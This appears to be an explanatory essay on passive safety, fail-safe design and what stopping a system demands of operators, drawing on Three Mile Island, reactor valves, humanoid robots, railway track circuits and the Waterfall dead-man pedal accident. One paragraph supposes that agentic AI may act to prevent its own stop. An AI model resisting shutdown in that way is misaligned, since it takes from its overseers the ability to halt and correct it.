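# Passive safety and fail-safe states as substitutes for operator competence

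## Safe states, passive safety and the skill they replace

Passive safety is protection that relies on natural laws, material properties or stored energy, and so needs no outside power, signals or action. In a related approach, fail-safe design, a specified failure leads the system directly to a safe state, a condition in which it does no unacceptable harm and can remain for a specified time. Engineers use both in reactors, on railways and in chemical plants so that a machine stops safely if it develops a fault, loses power or has no operator present. Both are intended to remove the need for operator competence, the ability of the people on duty to recognise danger, decide what to do and carry it out in time.

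### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows why designers want safety to depend less on operators' skill. Much of the protective equipment worked, but the operators then turned some of it down.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the main feedwater pumps of the plant's second reactor stopped. These pumps supply the water that takes heat from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor did the same seconds later. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped as steam while the staff believed the valve had closed, because a light on the control panel showed that the valve's power was off.

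About two minutes in, with pressure falling, two large emergency pumps started automatically, pushing some 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. This was the right response to a leak, and it didn't require anyone to diagnose one. But the staff saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the circuit. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because pressure in a full circuit is hard to control. So after roughly two and a half minutes an operator shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge. One had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

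The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. If the staff had left the emergency pumps running, the stuck valve would have been little more than a nuisance.

The NRC blames a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. The operators were following their training on misleading evidence, so it would be unfair to put this down to plain incompetence. One remedy is better operators with better instruments, and the NRC did overhaul training, staffing and control-room equipment. The other is a plant that relies less on its operators. In its 2008 policy on advanced reactors, the NRC told designers to consider shutdown systems with passive or inherent safety features, and safety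 systems that work with fewer operator actions. It also wanted those systems to make the reactor's condition easier for operators to understand, so it still expected operators to have a role.

### What the terms mean

By the late 1980s, people in the nuclear industry were using words like "passive" and "inherently safe" freely, often without definitions and sometimes with conflicting ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency brought specialists together to settle the meanings, and published *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* in 1991. The drafters set a "sanity test" that no definition should let anyone describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

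The 1991 report relies on the idea of a safe condition without defining it. Under the IAEA's current safety and security glossary, a reactor is in a safe state when it is subcritical, meaning that the chain reaction can no longer sustain itself, and the plant can keep up its fundamental safety functions stably for a long time. The Three Mile Island reactor was subcritical seconds after its shutdown, but it was not in a safe state because nothing assured its cooling. A "controlled state" need last only long enough for staff to arrange the move to a safe one. The *Glossary of terms* that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its draft 2026 safety principles has a more practical test, under which a plant is stable when its margins, such as the gap between the heat it can remove and the heat it produces, are steady or growing, or are large enough to cover any physical processes still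 to come.

In the IAEA's usage, a component or system is fail-safe when a given failure leads directly to a safe condition. If safety depends on a backup system starting up, the component that failed was not fail-safe. The term also applies only to a specified failure. For example, losing electric power should have closed the relief valve at Three Mile Island and kept the water in, so the valve was fail-safe with respect to a power cut, at least as far as leaks go. It was not fail-safe with respect to sticking open, which is what happened in the accident.

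Inherent safety is a stronger and narrower claim. It means that the designers have removed a particular hazard altogether through their choice of materials or basic design concept. The IAEA's example is a plant with nothing combustible in it, which is inherently safe against fire whatever else goes wrong. The IAEA took much of this from Trevor Kletz, who had written about safer chemical plants. A reactor, however, holds radioactive material that keeps giving off heat, enough spare reactivity to feed a power surge, and hot fluids under pressure. Eliminating all of these hazards in a reactor of practical size appears to be impossible, so the IAEA advises against calling a whole plant "inherently safe".

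Passive safety protects against a hazard without removing it or relying on outside help. The ONR places safety measures on a scale from manual through active to passive. A design moves towards the passive end as it depends less on human intervention, external power and moving parts.

The IAEA also defines a grace period, the time for which a plant maintains a safety function with no action by staff. Calculating it requires choosing which accidents to consider and how much radiation outside the plant is acceptable during that time, so a number of hours means little without those assumptions. Some in the industry had been using "walkaway safe" for much the same property. The IAEA wanted that phrase dropped because it suggests that staff may actually walk away, whereas "grace period" implies a time limit. The IAEA still gave this advice three decades later, in *Terms for Describing Advanced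 Nuclear Power Plants* (2023).

Foolproof means safe against human error, including mistaken but well-meant action, though not against sabotage. Three Mile Island lacked this property. A long grace period protects a plant when its crew does nothing, but the crew at Three Mile Island took the wrong action in good faith. Transparent safety is safety that is obvious or easy to understand. It depends on the observer, and the IAEA reserves the highest degree for designs that a layperson can follow.

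### What a change to a safe state requires

An appendix to the IAEA report sets out three things that a safety device must have if it is to take a system from its normal state to its safe one:

- something to initiate the change, such as a signal or a shift in temperature or pressure (the report's word is "intelligence");
- a force to make the change;
- a means of continuing to operate in the new state.

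A device that has all three within itself is passive. If any of them has to come from outside, it is active.

The shutdown at Three Mile Island had the first two items on the list. Rising pressure was a sound trigger, and the control rods dropped into the core under gravity, a sound force. The third item was missing because fuel keeps producing decay heat after the chain reaction stops, and removing that heat depended on pumps, valves and operators.

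Passivity also comes in degrees, which the IAEA sorts into four categories.

| Category | What may move | What starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No mechanical part and no working fluid | No signal needed | The metal cladding that holds radioactive material inside the fuel |
| B | A fluid, but no mechanical part | Heat or pressure conditions in the fluid | Water circulating naturally through a heat exchanger in a pool |
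| C | Mechanical parts, with or without a fluid | Forces within the system | A pressurised tank that empties into the reactor through a check valve (a one-way valve) when reactor pressure drops |
| D | Mechanical parts and fluids | An outside signal | Cooling water that flows in by gravity once battery-powered valves open |

Category D is a compromise in which execution is passive but initiation is active. The IAEA requires that the energy for starting come from a store such as a battery or compressed gas and that the valves that begin the process be single-action, and it excludes manual initiation. This exclusion matters for replacing skill because a system that waits for a person to press the button still needs a person who knows when to press it. Yet the 2023 IAEA publication, which describes the 1991 report as still the most common reference for classifying passive systems, defines a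 passive system as one with automatic or manual initiation. A vendor can therefore call a system passive under the newer wording when the older wording would have ruled it out, so a buyer needs to ask who or what starts it.

The drafters had a similar argument over moving parts. An early version of the 1991 definition required a passive component to have none, with exceptions in a footnote. Everyone could accept rupture discs, which are plates that burst at a set pressure, but some members doubted that check valves were reliable enough. The group eventually defined passivity by how a device works and treated reliability separately, reasoning that passive and active devices can both be reliable or unreliable depending on how well they are engineered. The current IAEA glossary has gone back to "no moving part", and it says that check valves and rupture discs need special consideration.

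*Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), gives some support to those who doubted the check valve. A check valve is very unlikely to fail when a pump drives water hard against it, but this may not be true under natural circulation, which pushes far more gently. When the driving force is this weak, gas that will not condense can collect in a pipe and block the flow. The circulation also weakens as the system works, because cooling reduces the temperature difference that drives it. Passive features can also start by accident, and some of these accidental starts would depressurise the reactor's cooling circuit or breach the containment.

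The case for passive design still holds. WENRA accepts that passive systems lengthen the grace period and reduce the opportunities for human error during operation. They remove some causes of failure, chiefly lost power and missed actions, but the designer still has to deal with others. In 1991 the IAEA listed mechanical breakage, structural failure and wilful interference among the things that can defeat a passive device. It also declined to rank its categories by merit. A category D device may serve better than a category A device, and fully active controls can be adjusted far more precisely, which is useful during an accident.

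### The parts of operator competence

To say that a device replaces the operator is too vague to check. The work has parts, and most devices take over only some of them. In a 2016 review of research on human reliability in nuclear plants, the NRC listed five functions: detecting and noticing, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. For judging a stop, four parts are enough:

- **Recognising** that there is a danger and what kind it is, which takes in both detecting and understanding.
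- **Deciding** what to do about it.
- **Acting**, correctly and in time.
- **Following up**, which means staying with the system, checking that the action worked and keeping the system safe afterwards.

Teamwork is part of all of them. The NRC's list doesn't include following up as a separate item, but the IAEA's third requirement makes one necessary, because somebody or something has to maintain the new state. Of the other two requirements, the self-contained trigger covers recognising and deciding, and the self-contained force covers acting.

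At Three Mile Island, the staff noticed more than a hundred alarms within minutes but misunderstood what was happening. Their decision to cut the water made sense given that misunderstanding, and they carried it out competently. More than two hours then passed before anyone closed off the leak. The automatic pumps had relieved the staff of recognising the problem, deciding what to do and acting, but the design let the staff take back all three tasks.

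Simpler devices can be divided in the same way. A track circuit, which uses the rails to detect a train, takes over part of recognising, as does a dead-man device, which stops a train when the driver no longer responds. An emergency stop button takes over much less than people tend to assume, because it makes acting easy but leaves recognising and deciding to whoever is nearby. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes a case at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although there was a marked stop button beside them that needed no training to use. The man died ten days later.

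An escalator is generally safe to stop, but in a process plant, as Perez points out, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to work through the shutdown steps in order. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar, but does not specify what that state is. AI is taking over the running of services that people depend on. Can a design supply the trigger, the force and the means of staying safe, so that whoever is on duty needs no competence to stop the service, or will stopping it always take people who understand what they are shutting down?

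## Deciding whether a system has a safe state

A trigger and a force are useful only if they can bring the system to a safe state. Some systems have no safe state, and others can reach one only at certain times or by a certain route. The first step in designing a stop is therefore to find out what the system does when all control is lost.

### The procedure

The first step is to list the hazards, which are everything about the system that could hurt someone, such as heat, pressure, moving parts or toxic contents. The list should include the loss of whatever the system provides, because a water or electricity supply can shut down in an orderly way and still leave the people who depend on it in danger. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, puts this analysis at the start of a safety system's life cycle, before design and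 installation.

The designer then asks, for each hazard, what would happen if power, control and people all vanished at that moment. The answer often depends on what the system is doing. A crane with an empty hook is harmless without power, but one holding ten tonnes over a road depends on its brake. So the designer has to repeat the question for start-up, full load, maintenance and any half-finished job. The designer should also consider losing power, control and people one at a time, since losing one can be worse than losing all three. Systems that need continuous control to stay safe in normal operation deserve particular care, and Lundteigen counts many machines among them.

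The last step is to ask whether one resting condition is safe against every hazard on the list, and for how long. If the condition that controls one hazard makes another worse, the designer has to remove a hazard, add equipment, or find a sequence of steps that deals with the hazards one at a time.

The weak point is the list of failures. Cox, Dee and Ogle point out in *When the Fail Open Valve Fails Closed* that hazard analysis relies on people to decide which failures are reasonable to expect, and that having safeguards in place can make people less likely to think anything might go wrong.

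### Choosing valve positions on a reactor vessel

Suppose a chemical reaction in a vessel gives off heat. A burner brings the contents up to temperature, and then cooling water in a jacket around the vessel keeps them from getting too hot. Compressed air moves the valves. If the air fails, a spring can push each valve open or closed, whichever the designer has chosen. (An electrically driven valve typically stays where it was when the power failed.) The textbook page *Valve Failure Modes* recommends choosing between open and closed based on the risks of the process rather than convention or habit.

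The failure positions of two of the valves are easy to choose. The fuel valve should fail closed, because an uncontrolled burner can only add heat. The cooling valve should fail open, because too much cooling spoils a batch, while too little may let the reaction run away. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, describes the same choice for a reactor with hot-water and cold-water valves. If the air or the control signal fails, the hot valve shuts and the cold one opens fully.

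The designer then works back from the valve to the temperature sensor, so that a broken wire or a burnt-out sensor also opens the cooling valve. In the large-engine cooling system described in *Valve Failure Modes*, a hotter engine therefore has to produce a weaker signal. That looks backwards to a technician, so the designer must document it. The operator's screen should still show 100% when the valve is wide open, because the operator will have no time to work out a reversed scale in an emergency.

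The third valve is a vent at the top of the vessel, and it has no position that suits every failure:

- **Closed.** If the reaction is still producing gas, the pressure has nowhere to go. AIChE's *Protect Tanks from Overpressure and Vacuum*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists a vent valve that fails closed among the causes of overpressure in tanks. It also notes that the causes of vacuum are often the reverse of these. With the burner off and the cooling fully on, vapour in the vessel condenses, and a sealed vessel that is not strong enough can buckle inwards.
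- **Open.** The vessel is much less likely to burst or buckle, but its contents can escape. The US Chemical Safety Board warns in CSB's *Hazards Posed by Dishcarges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems* that the material released to relieve pressure is often flammable or toxic.
- **Wherever it was.** This is right only if the valve happened to be in the right position when the failure occurred.

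The relief valve at Three Mile Island posed the same conflict. Such a valve has to open to keep the reactor vessel from breaking and stay shut at other times to keep the cooling water in, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief* explains.

When no vent position is safe, the designer has to change the equipment. One solution is to let the vent fail closed and add a separate relief device that opens under pressure alone and discharges into a catch tank. A second device lets inert gas in if the pressure drops too far. The vessel then has a resting condition that protects against all the listed hazards. Another solution is to make the batch so small that it could never burst the vessel, which makes the system inherently safe against bursting.

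Even when a safe state is easy to choose, it covers only the failures that the designer had in mind. "Fail-open" on a plant diagram describes what a valve does when it loses air or power. AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020) describes an incident in a batch reactor that was heated by steam and cooled with chilled water through a fail-open valve. A mechanical linkage on the valve broke, and the valve stayed shut while the control screen showed it fully open. The temperature rose and set off an alarm, and a second alarm warned of low cooling flow. The operator could not find the problem in seven minutes and did not open the emergency cooling bypass. The automatic shutdown system then dumped the reactor's contents into a containment pit. Nobody was hurt, but some material escaped into the environment.

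Removing power and signal separately would catch a different mistake. *A Process Incident Caused by Different Fail-Safe Positions for a Control Valve* describes a system that kept a blanket of gas over the contents of some very large vessels. One of its valves moved to one position if it lost its signal and to another if it lost air. During a shutdown, the vessels over-pressurised and leaked in and near an occupied building.

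### What a stop demands of the person

For the vessel, several valves must move, and in many plants the order matters. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, which differ in who can stop the system and what they have to know.

**An escalator is simple to stop**, since anyone who sees the danger needs only the willingness to press the emergency button. An emergency stop is abrupt, though, and can throw riders off balance. For routine halts, Washington's escalators had a gentler "glide stop" that took up to 60 inches. The city's transit authority at first avoided publicising the emergency buttons because it feared pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Boston's transit authority ran a publicity campaign after the fatal escalator accident there in February 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone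 used the button within about two minutes. That is only one case, but it suggests that people can learn to use the button.

**A sequenced stop** is needed in a process plant, where the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material. The person stopping it has to know the right order of steps, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Someone else may notice the danger first. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

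A railway has a **networked stop**, meaning that halting one train changes what is safe for the trains around it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to a place where people can get off. The passenger needs only to notice that something is wrong, but the driver and the controllers have to understand the state of the line.

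Stopping agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, combines these difficulties. The developer, the company using the system and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of it. Scheduled tasks and instructions already sent remain after the halt. The system may also act to prevent the stop, which an escalator, chemical plant or train cannot do. Whoever stops it needs technical knowledge and the cooperation of several organisations.

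Perez does not intend the four as a simple ranking, since a railway and a chemical plant are difficult in different ways. The four also describe systems as built, and a designer can change what stopping requires. In many process plants, sensors and automatic valves carry out the shutdown sequence once a measurement crosses a limit. The plant still needs a sequence, but people worked it out in advance, so the person on duty no longer has to remember it.

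### Stop categories for machines

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, makes a related distinction based on what happens to the power. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, gives the three categories as follows:

- **Category 0** is an uncontrolled stop, in which the machine loses power to its motors and other actuators immediately.
- **Category 1** is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power until the machine has come to a halt, and then lose it.
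- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the actuators still have power afterwards.

The risk assessment and the machine's function determine which stop category to use. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm follows the path until it is still. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the controls has a fault. Category 0 makes sense after a fault because a controlled stop relies on the controls to carry it out.

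wenglor's *Stop Category*, a short guide from a sensor manufacturer, says that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for stopping in the event of danger and that category 2 is not. Both of the permitted categories end with the power off, so the machine must be able to rest without it.

### A robot that falls when the power goes

A walking humanoid robot cannot do that. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how far existing safety methods could cover one. The four Siemens engineers used a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. It walked between two workstations along a conveyor, in a 3 by 1.5 metre space, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube.

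The conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain, which detects anyone crossing its beams, covered the open side. A signal from the light curtain or an emergency stop button went to a safety controller, which sent a stop command to the robot over a wireless link. In an ordinary machine, the command would open a pair of heavy switches called contactors and cut the power. Cutting the power would make a walking humanoid fall, so the robot's balancing software instead responded to the command by bringing it to a standstill and keeping it upright.

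Ding and colleagues divide the safety system into detection, evaluation and reaction. The first two consist of the light curtain, the button and the safety controller, which engineers can assess under existing standards by calculating how often they would fail dangerously. As an example, the paper cites a Siemens emergency-stop circuit for ordinary machines. The whole circuit, including contactors, has about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,000 years of continuous running. Ding and colleagues have not yet done the calculation for their own equipment.

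Certification does not extend to the reaction part. The balancing software does the job that contactors do in the ordinary circuit, and nobody has established its failure rate. The onboard computer that receives the stop command is not safety-rated either. The engineers therefore do not claim that the complete system is certified. They call the problem the "fail-passive gap" because machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe.

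The gap also affects where to put the light curtain. The standard formula is S = K × T + C, where S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard, K is the speed of an approaching person (1.6 metres per second for someone walking), T is the total time to stop and C is an allowance for reaching through the beams. The robot itself takes 0.3 to 1 second to stop, and the paper's worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, which seems to allow only 39 milliseconds for the wireless link. If the link takes the full 192 milliseconds that its watchdog timer permits, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. Leaving out C, the two times give distances of roughly 1.8 and 2 metres, which is a lot for such a small workspace. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. The distance is uncertain too, because most of T is the robot's own stopping time, which nobody can certify.

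Stopping faster is not always safer. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish its step before it can stand still, and stopping too sharply can knock it over.

The engineers broke the robot's connection to its controller in four different ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes cannot rule out a true failure rate as high as one in five. The trials also tested only the loss of the outside controller. Power and the balancing software, which the safe state depends on, kept working throughout.

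*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, examined whether the moment of the stop matters, also using a G1 that carried objects from a conveyor. For many moments in the robot's normal work, the team simulated it breaking off and moving to a standard upright pose. Stopping was unsafe at about 28% of the moments from simulated work and about 35% of those recorded from the real robot. The stopping routine took no account of the robot's surroundings, and most of the failures were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stayed still while its upper body hit something on the way to the pose, typically as it was picking up or putting down an object.

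So a machine can have a safe state but no safe way to reach it at a given moment. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise such moments, so that the robot could stop before it reached one. On five new runs with the real robot, the network caught 94% of the unsafe moments but also flagged 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting caught more than 99%, which the team says is good enough for SIL 2, the second of four standard levels of safety reliability. Ding and colleagues, three of whom worked on both papers, accept that the monitor can reduce the risk but do not think that a system trained on data provides a certifiable argument by itself. Their more cautious position is sounder. In simulation, the monitor's detection of unsafe moments also dropped from 89% to 75% when the floor had more grip than usual.

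It is also debatable whether standing still is a safe state. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but say they have not settled whether or when the robot loses power. As long as the robot needs power to stand, the stop better fits category 2, which wenglor rules out in the event of danger. In the IAEA's terms for reactors, a standing humanoid is closer to a controlled state than a safe one. It would reach a safe state if it then sat down or locked itself into a frame, because it could lose power without falling.

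In mid-2026, no published standard settled the matter. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had proposed one, explaining that the existing rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover the risks of machines that have to balance actively. The resulting document was still a committee draft. ISO defines the robots it covers as ones that could become unstable without power.

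### Systems that have to keep working

An aircraft in flight cannot stop until it has landed. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can keep working after a failure, which it needs to do when stopping would itself be dangerous. (A robotaxi in fast traffic has a milder version of the problem.)

An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state only by flying on until it lands, and even an order to stop flying has to allow for this. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model in March 2019 with immediate effect. Although the regulator had serious doubts about the aircraft, Perez recounts that the order let those already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

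An aircraft that breaks off a landing also has to keep flying. When an approach becomes unstable, pilots are supposed to climb away and try again, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites. Although the manoeuvre is required, it still depends on a pilot deciding to use it.

An airliner's safe state is parked on the ground. Designers duplicate engines, hydraulics and flight computers so that enough of the aircraft works for long enough to get there. After one failure the aircraft has less in reserve, and the crew may need to land early. Calling a system "fail-operational" or "fail-safe" therefore means little without specifying which failures it can tolerate and for how long.

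Life-support equipment may have no safe state. A patient who cannot breathe unaided comes to harm within minutes if the ventilator is switched off. Hospital ventilators have batteries and alarms, and staff keep a hand-squeezed bag nearby in case the machine fails. The bag needs no electricity, but someone must recognise the problem and know how to use the bag, so the final backup depends on operator competence.

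Whether life-support equipment has a safe state depends on how long the patient can manage without it. A dialysis machine has one because it can stop its blood pump and clamp the line, and the patient can usually wait hours or longer for another machine.

### A test for any system

To classify a system, pick the worst moment in its normal operation and answer these questions in order.

1. **If power, control and people vanished now, would every hazard stay within acceptable limits for the time required?** If so, the system reaches a safe state by letting go, and stopping it can be as simple as cutting the power.
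2. **If not, is there another condition that would pass the first question, and can the system get there from here?** If so, it has a safe state that it can reach only in sequence. The designer should list everything that has to keep working on the way, and for how long. Any step that relies on someone's judgement is one where operator competence still matters.
3. **If there is no such condition, what will take over the system's work when it fails?** The system has no safe state and must be fail-operational. Anyone who says that it is safe to stop has to show that the replacement will be ready in time.

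The reactor vessel passes the first question only with the extra relief equipment. The airliner passes the second question, as would a humanoid that could sit down from any position. The ventilator reaches the third question.

A system can have a safe state at one moment but not at the next, so a claim that the system as a whole has one must hold at the worst moment. If it doesn't, the designer can sometimes improve the result by restricting what the system may do, for instance by forbidding a crane to carry loads over a road.

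## Choosing what triggers the stop

A system with a safe state still needs a trigger to start it moving there, and different triggers replace different parts of operator competence. The trigger can be a person acting, such as a rider pressing the stop button on an escalator, or a person ceasing to act, such as a train driver who collapses and lets go of a pedal. It can also be equipment losing a signal, as when a train cuts off the current to a relay beside the track.

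| Trigger | Example | Recognising the danger | Deciding to stop | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person acts | Escalator stop button | Still needed | Still needed | Reduced to one push |
| A person ceases to act | Dead-man pedal | Replaced, but only for a driver who lets go | Replaced | Replaced |
| Equipment loses a signal | Track circuit | Replaced for trains and for many equipment faults | Replaced by a rule built into the wiring | Replaced only if the equipment also works the brakes |

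None of them does any following up, the fourth part of operator competence.

A trigger usually responds to something that is easier to detect than the danger itself. A pedal, for example, measures the force of a foot, which is only a rough guide to whether the driver is awake. If nothing detects the danger, the rest of the stop is useless. Perez cites a 2004 explosion in Glasgow, where a corroded underground pipe leaked gas into a basement with no gas detection.

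### The closed track circuit

The track circuit has been in use since 1872, and it is still the clearest example of a stop that begins when a signal disappears. The simplest version, as described in the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control Technology* (1976), works like this:

1. Insulated joints in the rails separate a length of track, called a block, from the track on either side.
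2. A battery at one end of the block sends a current along one rail, through a relay at the far end and back along the other rail. (A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet.)
3. While enough current flows, the electromagnet holds the relay's contacts up, and they complete the circuit for a green signal lamp.
4. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current takes this easier path, and too little reaches the relay.
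5. The relay drops. Its upper contacts open, which puts out the green lamp, and its lower contacts close, which lights the red one.

William Robinson, the American who invented this circuit, first tried the opposite arrangement, an "open" circuit in which the relay had no current until a train's axles joined the rails and completed the path. Roma (2022), in *William Robinson and the track circuit*, recounts that a railroad officer who had read Robinson's leaflets arranged a trial of it at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. The two designs give the same result when everything works and differ only when something fails.

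| Event | Closed circuit | Open circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The block is empty | Current holds the relay up: clear | The relay has no current: clear |
| A train enters | The axles divert the current and the relay drops: stop | The axles complete the circuit and the relay picks up: stop |
| A wire breaks | The relay drops: stop | The relay cannot pick up: clear, even with a train there |
| The battery goes flat | The relay drops: stop | The relay cannot pick up: clear, even with a train there |
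| Stray current reaches the relay | The relay can stay up: clear, even with a train there | The relay picks up: stop |

TrainWeb, a railway website, lists a broken rail, a broken wire, a low battery and a faulty relay among the faults that made the open circuit give a false indication. These were dangerous because no current meant no train, and a fault also stops the current. Robinson obtained his US patent for the closed circuit in August 1872.

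The closed circuit is an example of de-energise to trip, which means that power keeps the system running and losing power stops it. The signal can stay green only while the current flows. (Some proposals would similarly let AI chips run only while their licences keep being renewed.) If the signal's lamps lose power too, the signal goes dark, and drivers must treat this as an order to stop.

All this relies on the relay dropping when its current fails. If it stuck in the raised position, the signal would show green with a train in the block. Railways therefore use specially built "vital" relays in safety circuits. Their moving part falls under its own weight, without a spring. Metal contacts can weld together when a fault sends too much current through them, so at least one of each pair contains carbon, which cannot weld. The chance of such a relay staying closed without power is so small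 that engineers treat it as zero, according to *Automatic Train Control Technology*.

The last row of the table shows the drawback of the closed design. Hadaway (1967), a London Transport engineer, illustrated it in *Fail Safe* with a signal circuit that a designer might draw if the only aim were to save power. Its relays stayed off most of the time, and a single broken connection could leave a false green. Hadaway called it "quite impracticable", but noted that it had one great merit: stray current turned the signal red, a protection the conventional circuit lacks.

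The closed design is still the better choice, because broken wires and lost power are much more common than stray current. Engineers can also make some stray-current faults harmless. London Transport ran each circuit's outgoing and return wires together inside an earthed lead sheath. If damage made the outgoing wire touch the return wire or the sheath, a fuse blew, cutting the power and turning the signal red. Wiring mistakes and poor maintenance can still defeat such precautions.

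Even when a signal works perfectly, the driver must still see the red light and brake. Hadaway therefore thought that only a trainstop, or something equivalent, made the system fully fail-safe. A trainstop is an arm beside the track that is raised when the signal is red and trips the brakes of any train that passes it. The equipment then acts in place of the driver, as well as recognising and deciding.

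### When the circuit misses a train

A wrong-side failure leaves protective equipment showing or permitting something unsafe. A track circuit can fail this way even when all its parts are in good order, if the train makes poor electrical contact with the rails. Rail Engineer's *Train detection* describes the circuit as proving that a section of track is empty, but not that a train is there, because any fault gives the same indication as a train. The article's examples show, however, that the circuit can wrongly indicate that an occupied section is empty. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, and a light train may not press hard enough to break through. Better brakes have added to the problem. Disc brakes let the wheels wear smooth, whereas the brake blocks on older trains rubbed on the wheel's running surface and kept it rough enough to pierce a thin film.

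Railways have several remedies for track circuits that fail to detect a train. Many modern trains carry a device that induces a voltage between wheel and rail to help the circuit detect them. In the 1970s, San Francisco's BART system added computers that kept a block marked as occupied until the train was detected two blocks further on, so a train that the circuit stopped detecting was still protected from behind.

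Britain now prefers axle counters for new signalling schemes. These count the axles entering and leaving a section, so rust, leaves and floodwater don't affect detection. Unlike a track circuit, an axle counter has to store its count. *Automatic Train Control Technology* gave this as a reason not to use such systems as the main form of detection on metros, since a power cut could erase the locations of all the trains. Modern axle counters therefore show the section as occupied when power returns. Someone then has to establish that it is clear before resetting the counter, which can take some time and again relies on operator competence.

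A track circuit recovers on its own after a power cut, but it is more prone to spurious trips, which are stops when there is no danger. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) lists blown fuses, cable theft, loose connections and flooding among the causes. Trains stop at red signals while technicians look for the fault, and staff then keep some services moving at reduced speed by signalling manually. A spurious trip therefore causes delays and also leaves people to keep trains apart, a job they do less often than the equipment does, and under pressure.

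### Dead-man devices and the Waterfall accident

A track circuit can stop a train because of what is ahead, but it can't detect the driver's condition. A dead-man device gives some indication of it by requiring the driver to keep a handle twisted or a pedal pressed. Letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes, so nobody else has to notice that the driver has collapsed, as long as the driver lets go when collapsing.

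On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla left Waterfall station with 47 passengers and two crew. It accelerated at full power for over a minute, entered a curve at about 117 km/h and overturned. The curve's speed limit was 60 km/h, and the train would tip over at about 110. The driver and six passengers died. The official investigation report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, possibly because of heart trouble.

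The train had a dead-man pedal, which the driver was probably using, and a twist grip on the power handle. To find out why neither had stopped the train, investigators put three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight in a simulator and had them act unconscious. Anyone over 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal could hold it down with the weight of their legs. The driver weighed about 118 kg. A person of that weight could also hold it down with one foot while sitting with crossed legs, or by slumping with a knee or foot wedged against the cab fittings. An unconscious driver could sometimes keep the twist grip in position too.

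Measurements on the wrecked train and five others help to explain this. Pressing the pedal into position took 84 to 96 newtons. It then stayed there until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object. The drawings specified no minimum for this release force. The only documented maintenance test, in which an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, did not check whether the pedal would release under a limp leg.

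The device detected whether there was enough force on a pedal. A conscious driver usually supplied that force, but a heavy unconscious driver or a stick could too. Some drivers used to wedge the handle of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. Investigators checked 29 carriages at random and found matching wear marks in all of them. In eight, someone had also added a gum-like substance, apparently for grip. There was no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had wedged the pedal. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the controls, and people are probably more likely to defeat a device that requires constant effort.

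The railway had known about the leg-weight problem for 14 years. An instructor reported it in November 1988, soon after the trains entered service. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce it, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver above 115 kg. The manufacturer's lawyers later argued that no foot pedal can be free of limitations and that the railway's specification had not asked for one. They may well be right about pedals, but a known limitation is a reason to add another safeguard. The railway's medical procedures for train crew instead assumed that the pedal would always catch a driver who collapsed, which weakened the checks meant to keep unfit drivers out of the cab.

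### Vigilance devices

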